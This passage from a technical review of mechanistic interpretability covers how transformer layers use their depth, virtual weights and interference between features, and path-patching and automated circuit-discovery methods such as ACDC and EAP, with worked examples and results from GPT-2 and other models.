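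In nearly all the model families, skipping early layers affected later computation more than skipping late ones, and the difference usually grew with model size. In ESM3, which also takes in protein structure, the weakest effects came mainly from the earliest layers. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each input, the difference did not grow with size. All the models that were not trained to predict the next token had a second region of weak influence near the beginning. The weak influence of late layers therefore does not seem to result from next-token prediction, although the position of the weak layers varies.

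### Whether harder problems use more layers

A problem with several steps should in theory need several layers, because a transformer cannot use an intermediate result until a later layer. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in questions that require a model to chain several facts together, known as multi-hop questions, and in mathematics problems of varying difficulty. They calculated a depth score,

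d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ,

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. The score is higher when later layers matter more. It did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty of the problem.

The researchers also replaced the stream at one token and one layer with an uninformative average, to find the layer after which the model no longer depended on information from that token. In a chain of arithmetic, all the numbers stopped mattering at roughly the same depth, about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the steps in order, it should have depended on the later numbers until later layers.

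The null result is based on only 20 examples per level of difficulty. The depth score counts only effects on later positions, so it could miss steps the model performs in series at the position where it produces the answer. The result also does not rule out multi-step computation in individual cases, such as a question about Dallas that one model answered by first representing Texas.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a more controlled test. They generated short family stories in which a model had to combine between two and ten relationships, with 100 stories for each number of relationships. Every answer was a single word such as "grandson". In several of the larger models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to favour the right answer several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller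 models showed little difference.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original activations at individual layers and positions. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began moving to other positions at earlier layers. It also reached the final position earlier, but not when the stories involved a wider variety of relationships. The evidence for pretrained models is therefore limited, as the paper acknowledges. The evidence was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after the researchers retrained all the parameters on the task.

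Training also seems to matter in the experiments by Csordás and colleagues. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but retraining a Llama model on the same kind of problem made only a marginal difference. General-purpose language models may have little room to adapt their layers to one task because those layers are also needed for all their other tasks.

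### Dependence between neighbouring layers

The tests above might suggest that layers make largely separate contributions. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested this idea by isolating what layers compute only in combination. Let gⱼ(h) be what layer j writes when it receives the stream h. For an earlier layer i, the joint part is

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

Layer j's dependence on layer i is the difference between what layer j writes after layer i has acted and what it would write if layer i were missing. If the difference is zero, the layers act independently. For three or more layers, Kim and Lim run every subset of them and subtract the effects due to smaller groups.

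They applied this to neighbouring layers in seven language models at different stages of training. For pairs of layers, the joint part grew during training from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80 times the length of the second layer's output. For groups of six, it grew from at most 0.07 to between 0.37 and 1.40. Because these are ratios of lengths and can exceed 1, they do not measure the share of the output that depends on the layers acting together.

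Removing the joint part also made predictions worse. For pairs of layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 6.6, while subtracting a random vector of the same length multiplied it by 3.0. Removing the joint part did more damage than subtracting the random vector for every model and group size, though the margin was small for Amber-7B. Kim and Lim tested only neighbouring layers, so their experiments don't show whether distant layers cooperate.

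*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which pairs of layers write. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

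To test whether the earlier layer caused this response, the researchers scaled its contribution to the next layer's input up or down. The correction grew almost linearly with the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, which may be a form of self-repair.

The next layer almost completely cancelled what the earlier layer wrote along some of its main directions and strengthened it along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this. If this is right, much of what a layer writes never reaches distant layers. An analyst looking for long-range connections would then have to check both that a feature survives the next layer and that some later layer could read it.

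### Three claims about layered computation

Describing a network as working "layer by layer" can conflate different claims. The most literal is that each layer receives only what the previous layer wrote, which is false by construction in a residual network. A weaker claim, that trained layers respond mainly to the layer just before them, could still be true of a particular model. This claim is consistent with the corrections that Patrawala et al. found, but not with the strong direct effects between distant layers in Llama 3.1 70B.

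A single step of a computation is often spread across many layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early logit-lens readings mostly favour common words, which later layers gradually replace with words that suit the context. In the family stories, Curth and colleagues could read relationship words starting about two-thirds of the way through each model, but the last few layers usually made the model's predictions less certain again. Lad and colleagues divide processing into four stages, each covering a range of layers.

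In some small models, though, a step-by-step description works well. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, 2026) trained transformers on artificial languages for which the best prediction algorithm is known. They built a theoretical network that carries out one step of the algorithm per layer, and its internal representations approximately matched those of the trained transformers. The algorithm works up from words to larger units and then back down to the next word. Its steps run in a strict order, but it still needs long-range connections because some results from the early layers have to remain available until near the end. Giving the transformers more layers spread the same pattern over the greater depth. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in one pair of Qwen 2.5 models, where layers at the same relative depth corresponded best.

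The claim that the order of the layers hardly matters holds only for some ranges of layers, and those ranges differ between models. In Kim and Lim's experiments, removing layers 22 to 25 from Pythia-6.9B roughly doubled its perplexity, from 19.3 to 39.7, while removing layers 3 to 6 raised it to more than 8,000. In Amber-7B, removing four layers near the beginning did about as much damage as removing four near the end.

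The spacing of skipped layers also matters. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its original accuracy on GSM8K when consecutive skips were not allowed, but only 40% when they were. Its most dispensable layers were mostly in the first 40–60% of the network, whereas Llama's would be expected in the second half. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to which layers an analyst can ignore in another.

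## Reading direct connections from the weights

Layer-skipping tests require running the model, and their results depend on the prompts. An analyst can also look for long-range connections in the weights, which are the same for every input. This works because blocks write to the residual stream and read from it by matrix multiplication, and two matrix multiplications in a row can be combined into one.

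### Virtual weights between two blocks

Suppose that an early MLP block has neuron activations a and output matrix W₁, so it adds W₁a to the stream. Let r be everything else in the stream when a later block multiplies it by its input matrix R₂. Leaving out normalisation, the later block receives

R₂(W₁a + r) = R₂W₁a + R₂r.

The product R₂W₁ therefore acts like a matrix of weights that connects the earlier block's neurons directly to the later block's. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. The formula is the same for neighbouring blocks and for blocks 50 layers apart.

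Each virtual weight is the dot product of the vector one neuron writes and the vector of weights another reads with. For example, in a two-dimensional stream, if an early neuron writes (2, 1) for each unit of activation and a late neuron reads with weights (3, −4), the virtual weight is 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. Another early neuron that writes (4, 3) has a virtual weight of 0 to the same late neuron, even though it writes a longer vector.

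Virtual weights also avoid a problem with studying the stream itself, whose individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting every matrix to match would change those coordinates but not the model's behaviour or the virtual weights.

A virtual weight describes only a direct connection and omits any influence that passes through the blocks in between. The direct contribution on a given prompt is the virtual weight multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation and divided by the normalisation divisor at the later block.

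### Composition between attention heads

For attention heads, the calculation uses two combined matrices. The OV matrix, the product of a head's output and value matrices, determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. The QK matrix, the product of its query and key matrices, determines how strongly the head attends from one position to another. An earlier head writes through its OV matrix, and a later head can read the result through its query, key or value matrix.

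| Type of composition | What the earlier head's output affects | Product of matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the later head looks for from the current position | QK₂ᵀOV₁ |
| Key | Which earlier positions match | QK₂OV₁ |
| Value | What information the later head moves | OV₂OV₁ |

To summarise each product as one number, Elhage and colleagues use a composition score. For value composition, it is

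‖OV₂OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ ‖OV₁‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The other two scores replace OV₂ with QK₂ᵀ or QK₂. A score of 0 means that the later head ignores every direction in which the earlier one writes. Random matrices also have positive scores, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

In their two-layer attention-only model, the only substantial scores were for key composition between one first-layer head and the induction heads in the second layer. Most other pairs scored lower than random matrices. A software bug introduced an error into the original diagram of these scores, and the researchers later published a corrected one.

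The score worked less well in a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, calculated it for pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs involving a random head. The score covers everything a head can write, so it can miss a connection that uses only one or two directions.

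### Low-rank channels in GPT-2

Many components share the stream, but each head uses only a small part of it, so connections between heads are likely to be narrow. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's output can vary only within a 64-dimensional subspace. Different pairs of heads could therefore communicate through different subspaces without much interference.

Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, provide some evidence that the residual stream's limited size hurts model performance. They replaced the stream with a matrix that they could enlarge without making the rest of the model bigger. Their design needed 58% less computation and 25% fewer parameters than a standard transformer to reach the same loss. But it also changed how blocks store and retrieve information, so the larger stream may not explain the whole improvement.

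Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to search for narrow channels. The decomposition expresses a head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The researchers then calculated composition scores for one component at a time.

They tested this on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a duplicate-token head in layer 3 detects that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to reduce a layer 9 mover head's attention to "John", so the mover head copies "Mary" instead.

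The components made these connections much clearer. In one inhibition head, a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, and the duplicate-token head connected to them mainly through two. But the researchers found no such outliers in the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, so not every connection relies on so few components.

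Editing the weights showed that the channels mattered. The researchers measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although one of the four heads had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04, so the strongest part of what a head writes is not necessarily the part that a particular later head uses.

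The inhibition channel carries information about position. Increasing one component made the mover head avoid one of the two names, and decreasing it made the head avoid the other, whichever name the sentence repeated. Interventions on small subspaces can have effects that don't reflect how the model normally works, so the researchers also swapped the inhibition components between matched sentences. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name, but reversed its choice in only 35% of cases.

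In a second task, the prompt listed 3 to 20 objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing object. Merullo and colleagues took the main components of three inhibition heads, which together span a three-dimensional subspace, and varied them over a grid of values. Different regions of this subspace made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up, which could explain why the model does badly on long lists.

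The researchers then set the three components to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. For lists of eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy for lists of four. The later layers can therefore use a more precise signal than they normally receive. But the intervention does not make GPT-2 better at working out which object is missing, because it uses the position of the right answer.

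Reading weights can also suggest where to look for new circuits. Starting from one known inhibition component, Merullo and colleagues could pick out many of the other heads in the name circuit by their scores. They also found that a head in layer 8, which earlier work had not linked to copying, was strongly connected to the mover head. This head seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next, but changing its output had inconsistent effects on the mover head. The method is harder to apply to the many newer models with rotary position embeddings. These transform queries and keys according to their positions, so no single QK matrix describes how a head compares them.

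### Erased and fading signals

A large virtual weight can be misleading if another part of the network removes the signal before it reaches the later layer. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some neurons and heads free up room in the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative. They found neurons whose output weights pointed in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights.

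Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a clear case in a four-layer language model. They measured how much of a head's output w remained in the stream h with the projection ratio

(h · w) / ‖w‖²,

which is 1 when all of w is present and 0 when none is. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output. When the researchers subtracted this output from the value inputs of the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The erasing heads were therefore responding to the first-layer head.

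In this model, the virtual weights from the first-layer head to the fourth layer correctly describe the direct path, but they leave out the path through the erasing heads, which carries nearly the same signal with the opposite sign. An analyst who looked only at the direct path would greatly overestimate the head's influence on the fourth layer.

Direct logit attribution has the same weakness. Janiak and colleagues wrote a prompt about a cupboard that the model answered with "bottom", a word that happened to align with the first-layer head's output. Direct logit attribution indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top", even when they gave the head unrelated text as input. They recommend checking such results with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it does not show how often later layers erase an output this completely.

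An early signal can also fade without being erased, because normalisation divides it by the norm of the residual stream, which can grow from layer to layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 study, found that in GPT-2 XL the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, a vector that layer 5 writes and no later layer changes would have about a fifth of its original strength after normalisation at layer 41 (1/1.045³⁶ ≈ 0.2).

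The researchers favour the explanation that it is easier for a model to drown out old information than to delete it. Each block receives only the normalised stream, which makes it hard to write a vector of exactly the right length to cancel an earlier one. They did not test this explanation directly, and the stream shrank over some layers in a few of the other models. The four-layer model also erases information, so cancellation is possible despite normalisation.

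An early signal that has faded in this way can still matter to a late block with large input weights in that particular direction.

### Virtual weights between features

Virtual weights are generally easier to interpret between features than between neurons. Researchers can get the features from a transcoder, a sparse stand-in for an MLP block that learns to predict the block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the stream when active. The virtual weight from an earlier feature i to a later feature j is

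Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ.

On a given prompt, feature i directly contributes aᵢVᵢⱼ to the input of feature j at the same token, where aᵢ is the activation of feature i. The activation depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ does not. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives an example of why this separation is useful. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames could do the same. The virtual weights include both connections. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models of biological cells.

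Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. To compute the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, they add up all the decoder vectors that i writes before j reads the stream, then take the dot product of the sum with j's encoder vector eⱼ. This weight describes only the direct path along the stream, which they distinguish from paths through attention heads, whose strength varies with the attention pattern.

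### Interference and its corrections

The main problem with virtual weights is interference. Because of superposition, nearly every pair of features has some virtual weight. Interference weights are virtual weights that exist because features share limited space, and that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Interference can easily hide real connections. In a 768-dimensional stream, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.036. Among a million random targets, the largest dot product would be around 0.18. A useful connection with a virtual weight of 0.1 would rank far below the largest random ones.

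Ameisen and colleagues saw this in an 18-layer language model when they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their group's main reason for tracing circuits on one prompt at a time.

One remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 addition problems and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 directly promoted answers ending in 5.

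The alternative is to take into account how often two features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Ameisen and colleagues adopted from the earlier transcoder work, is

ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) aᵢ] Vᵢⱼ,

where E means the average over a large collection of text, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target feature is active and 0 when it is not. A pair that is never active together gets a score of 0, however large its virtual weight.

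Weak activations of a feature are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to text where the target is strongly active:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) Vᵢⱼ.

Suppose Vᵢⱼ is 0.5. On 10% of tokens the source has an activation of 2 and the target has an activation of 3. On another 10% the source is inactive and the target has an activation of 1, and on the rest both are inactive. ERA is 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. E[aᵢaⱼ] is 0.6 and E[aⱼ] is 0.4, so TWERA is (0.6 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.75. When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable.

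Both corrections can miss inhibition. If a feature for French text completely turns off a feature for English idioms, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both 0. If the inhibition is only partial, the scores still leave out the cases where it turned the target off.

TWERA also gave high scores to many pairs with extremely small virtual weights, because the features were often active together. This might reflect a common cause, such as both features responding to the same word, more than one feature's influence on the other. The corrections need activation statistics, so an analyst who uses them is no longer reading connections from the weights alone.

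### Interference in a one-layer model

To identify specific interference weights in a trained transformer, Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) built a model small enough that they could measure how individual virtual weights affect the loss. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation so that the matrix products are exact. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP block and carried its errors forward separately.

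They then wrote out every virtual weight. Inputs consist of 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, which makes 5,120 sources.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
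| Inputs to features through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores between inputs | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The virtual weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They cannot all vary independently because they are products of the same smaller matrices.

One clear example of interference comes from a model that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The model's largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight has little effect because other paths through the model suppress "utions".

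Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w into the logit of one token, it is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. If p is almost 0 whenever the source is active, even a large weight has little effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

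Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. For a weight into a logit, it is

E[log(1 − p(1 − exp(−sw))) + sw·c],

where c is 1 if the token is the correct next one and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is negative whenever the source is active, because the weight takes probability away from all the other tokens. The second term can make up for this only when the promoted token is correct. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", that weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

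Large virtual weights were sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic tokens, which were ineffective or harmful.

A third feature, which activates on line breaks in computer code, shows why inhibition matters. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, but position information arriving through attention mostly cancelled them out. The most effective inputs included strong negative weights from spaces and other blank tokens. Attention signalled that the text was code, and the negative weights kept the feature from activating strongly on blanks other than line breaks. The researchers could detect this inhibition because, for weights into features, they recalculated whether the target would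 be active without the weight. ERA and TWERA do not include this step.

In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness is therefore a good guide to some of the most important connections, but it does not cleanly separate real connections from interference.

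The researchers also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The original loss was 3.38 nats per token. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest virtual weights first raised the loss much more.

Even so, the remaining 15% amounts to about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a larger random sample had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were tiny. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough to make the model readable, and that choosing better features would probably help more than improving the score.

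A one-layer model can show that interference exists but not how it grows with depth. In a deeper network, many more pairs of features interact through the same stream, which could make interference worse, though larger models also usually have wider streams. Calculating helpfulness for every weight takes too much compute even in this small model.

Another approach is to train models so that their weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, trains transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. According to Turner and colleagues, this makes circuits simpler but reduces capability somewhat, although larger models improve the trade-off. They also cite a replication in which Drori found that the circuits could be small and easy to interpret without matching what the model computes.

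## Testing a single connection by intervention

A virtual weight shows how strong a connection could be, but not how much a particular behaviour depends on it. To test this, researchers change the signal the connection carries and measure the effect on the output. Isolating one connection is difficult because every later block reads the same running sum, so a change meant for one block normally reaches all of them.

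### From activation patching to path patching

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in the respect under study. If the original prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the altered prompt might be "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a drink to", which uses three unrelated names. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs it on the original prompt again with one component's output replaced by its value from the altered prompt. The model recomputes everything after that component, and the experimenter measures the change in the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This change is the component's total effect through all later paths, so it does not show which path carried the signal.

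Path patching changes the signal along only one route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their procedure tests the connection from an attention head to a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream, which produces the logits.

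1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Freeze every other attention head at its original output.
3. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more and change only the receiver's input, giving it the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond.
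5. Measure the change in the logit difference, averaged over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLP blocks and normalisation recompute, so their "direct" effects can include signals that an MLP transformed on the way. Isolating a long-range connection in the strict sense requires freezing the MLPs as well.

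### A worked example

Suppose a made-up network has three blocks and two directions in its stream, A and B. On the original prompt, block 1 writes 3 on A. Block 2 reads A and writes half of it, 1.5, on B. Block 3 reads A + 2B, which is 3 + 3 = 6. On the altered prompt, block 1 writes 0 on A.

| Signal replaced | A at block 2 | A at block 3 | B at block 3 | Block 3 reads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
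| None | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Everything block 1 sends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Block 1 to block 3 only | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Block 1 to block 2 only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Activation patching gives the second row, a total effect of 6. It would also give 6 if block 3 read 4B and did not read A, so that there was no direct connection. Path patching gives the third row and shows that the direct connection, which skips block 2, carries 3 of the 6, while the other 3 passes through block 2.

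The effects of the two routes add up to the total here only because every step is linear. Suppose block 3 outputs the amount by which its reading exceeds 4, or 0 if the reading is lower. Its original output is then 2. Cutting either route lowers the reading to 3 and the output to 0, so each route seems to contribute 2, but cutting both also lowers the output by only 2. Real networks have nonlinear steps, so a direct effect in one is not a share of the total effect.

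### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, it gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for the heads that directly affected them, then for the heads that affected those heads, and so on.

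The chain described earlier, from a duplicate-token head through inhibition heads to a mover head, is one branch of the circuit. In the other branch, induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads, also signal to the inhibition heads that "John" is repeated and where it first appeared.

| Sending heads | Layers | Receiving input | Layers | Whole layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | Keys of induction heads | 5, 6 | 0 to 3 |
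| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | Values of inhibition heads | 7, 8 | 3 to 7 |
| Induction | 5, 6 | Values of inhibition heads | 7, 8 | 0 to 2 |
| Inhibition | 7, 8 | Queries of mover heads | 9, 10 | 0 to 2 |
| Mover | 9, 10 | Logits | After 11 | 1 to 2 |

The longest connection runs from a duplicate-token head in layer 0 to an inhibition head in layer 8. The duplicate-token head writes its result at the second "John", and the inhibition head reads it from there when the model processes the last word.

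But eight MLP blocks lie between these two heads, and any of them could have transformed the signal. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task. The evidence of a direct connection is better for the duplicate-token head in layer 3, because Merullo and colleagues also found a strong match between its weights and those of the inhibition heads.

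The full circuit contains 26 heads. Some play minor or opposing roles, including two "negative" heads in layers 10 and 11 that lower the logit of the correct name. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

The circuit also suggests that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a drink to", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect. They point out that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

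### Comparing a skip path with a path through a layer

Path patching can also test a hypothesis about many paths at once. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) give each path from input to output its own copy of the input. They feed the original text to the paths that are important under the hypothesis and unrelated text to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should stay the same on every token.

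They used this to check the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. In that account, an induction head copies a token that it reads directly from the embedding, through the skip connection around the first layer. They scored each hypothesis from 0% to 100%. A score of 0% meant it did no better than treating every path through the two induction heads as unimportant, and 100% meant the losses were identical.

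| Input to the induction heads | Simple hypothesis | Score | With extra paths through the first layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Skip connection only | 64.1% | Add the same token through first-layer heads | 86.2% |
| Query | Skip connection only | 48.7% | Add the same token through first-layer heads | 72.6% |
| Key | Previous-token head only | 53.3% | Use all first-layer heads, but only the current and previous tokens | 55.8% |

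The skip connection carries much of the token information, but the induction heads also use copies that have passed through the first layer. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they write a transformed version of it into the residual stream.

The three simple hypotheses together scored only 28.2%. Adding the first-layer paths, a slightly longer window of recent tokens, and one head's tendency to copy words likely to recur raised the score to 73.5%. A high score means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. For example, if a majority of ten identical components determines an answer, any six of them will appear to explain it completely.

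How much the skip path matters also depends on the architecture. Gibson and colleagues traced an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer with MLPs and found that the second attention block's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP, even though an induction head does not need that MLP.

### Searching for edges automatically

Testing connections by hand is slow, and the researcher has to guess where to look. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in the model and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge with its value from an altered prompt and measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from the original model's. If the increase is below a chosen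 threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

Their graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, slightly more than the count given earlier. In a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run found nine heads, all in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. That run took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but it did not separate queries, keys and values. Some larger runs took hours.

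Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges one by one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of changing an edge from the gradient. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

(u′ − u) · ∂L/∂v,

where u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the original and altered prompts, L is the metric, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂v is its gradient with respect to the receiver's input. The researchers average the scores over pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the highest.

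Two forward passes supply u and u′, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. A receiver's input is a sum, so the same gradient applies to every edge that enters it. Scoring an edge that spans ten layers takes no more computation than scoring one between adjacent layers. ACDC's metric, the divergence from the original model's output, cannot be used here because it is at its minimum in the original run, where its gradient is zero.

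EAP assumes that the output changes linearly with the signal. In the made-up network with the threshold, the gradient for the direct connection into block 3 is 1, so EAP predicts that the output will fall by 3. It actually falls by 2, because it cannot go below zero.

A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the altered input x′ and the original input x:

(u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.

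With m = 1, this is ordinary EAP. In the made-up network, the gradient is 1 only over the last third of the way from x′ to x. With many steps, EAP-IG therefore gives a score of 1 to each of the two connections entering block 3. These scores add up to the total effect of 2, but cutting either connection alone also causes a loss of 2, which is twice its score.

The same thing happens in real models. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that EAP-IG scores do not closely match activation patching results, yet the circuits chosen using EAP-IG are highly faithful, meaning they reproduce the full model's behaviour. Three steps were enough on the tasks it tested, but the paper recommends five, which makes EAP-IG five times as slow as EAP.

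### How the methods compare

ACDC differs most clearly from EAP and EAP-IG in speed. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) to find a circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large on an A100, while EAP and EAP-IG each took less than ten seconds.

Accuracy is harder to judge because nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model. Syed and colleagues measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. The researchers concluded that EAP overestimated those effects by about a factor of two. The result improved when they ran ACDC on the edges EAP had kept.

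The hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard. To turn the indirect-object circuit into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in a sending group to every head in the receiving group and added connections to the MLPs, which gave 1,041 edges. Wang and colleagues had not tested most of these individually, so an algorithm that correctly leaves out an unused long edge can be penalized for doing so.

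Newer benchmarks mostly measure faithfulness instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) and that other gradient-based methods are competitive. Gradient methods have thus become the practical default, although ACDC or individual path patching is still useful for checking the edges they find.

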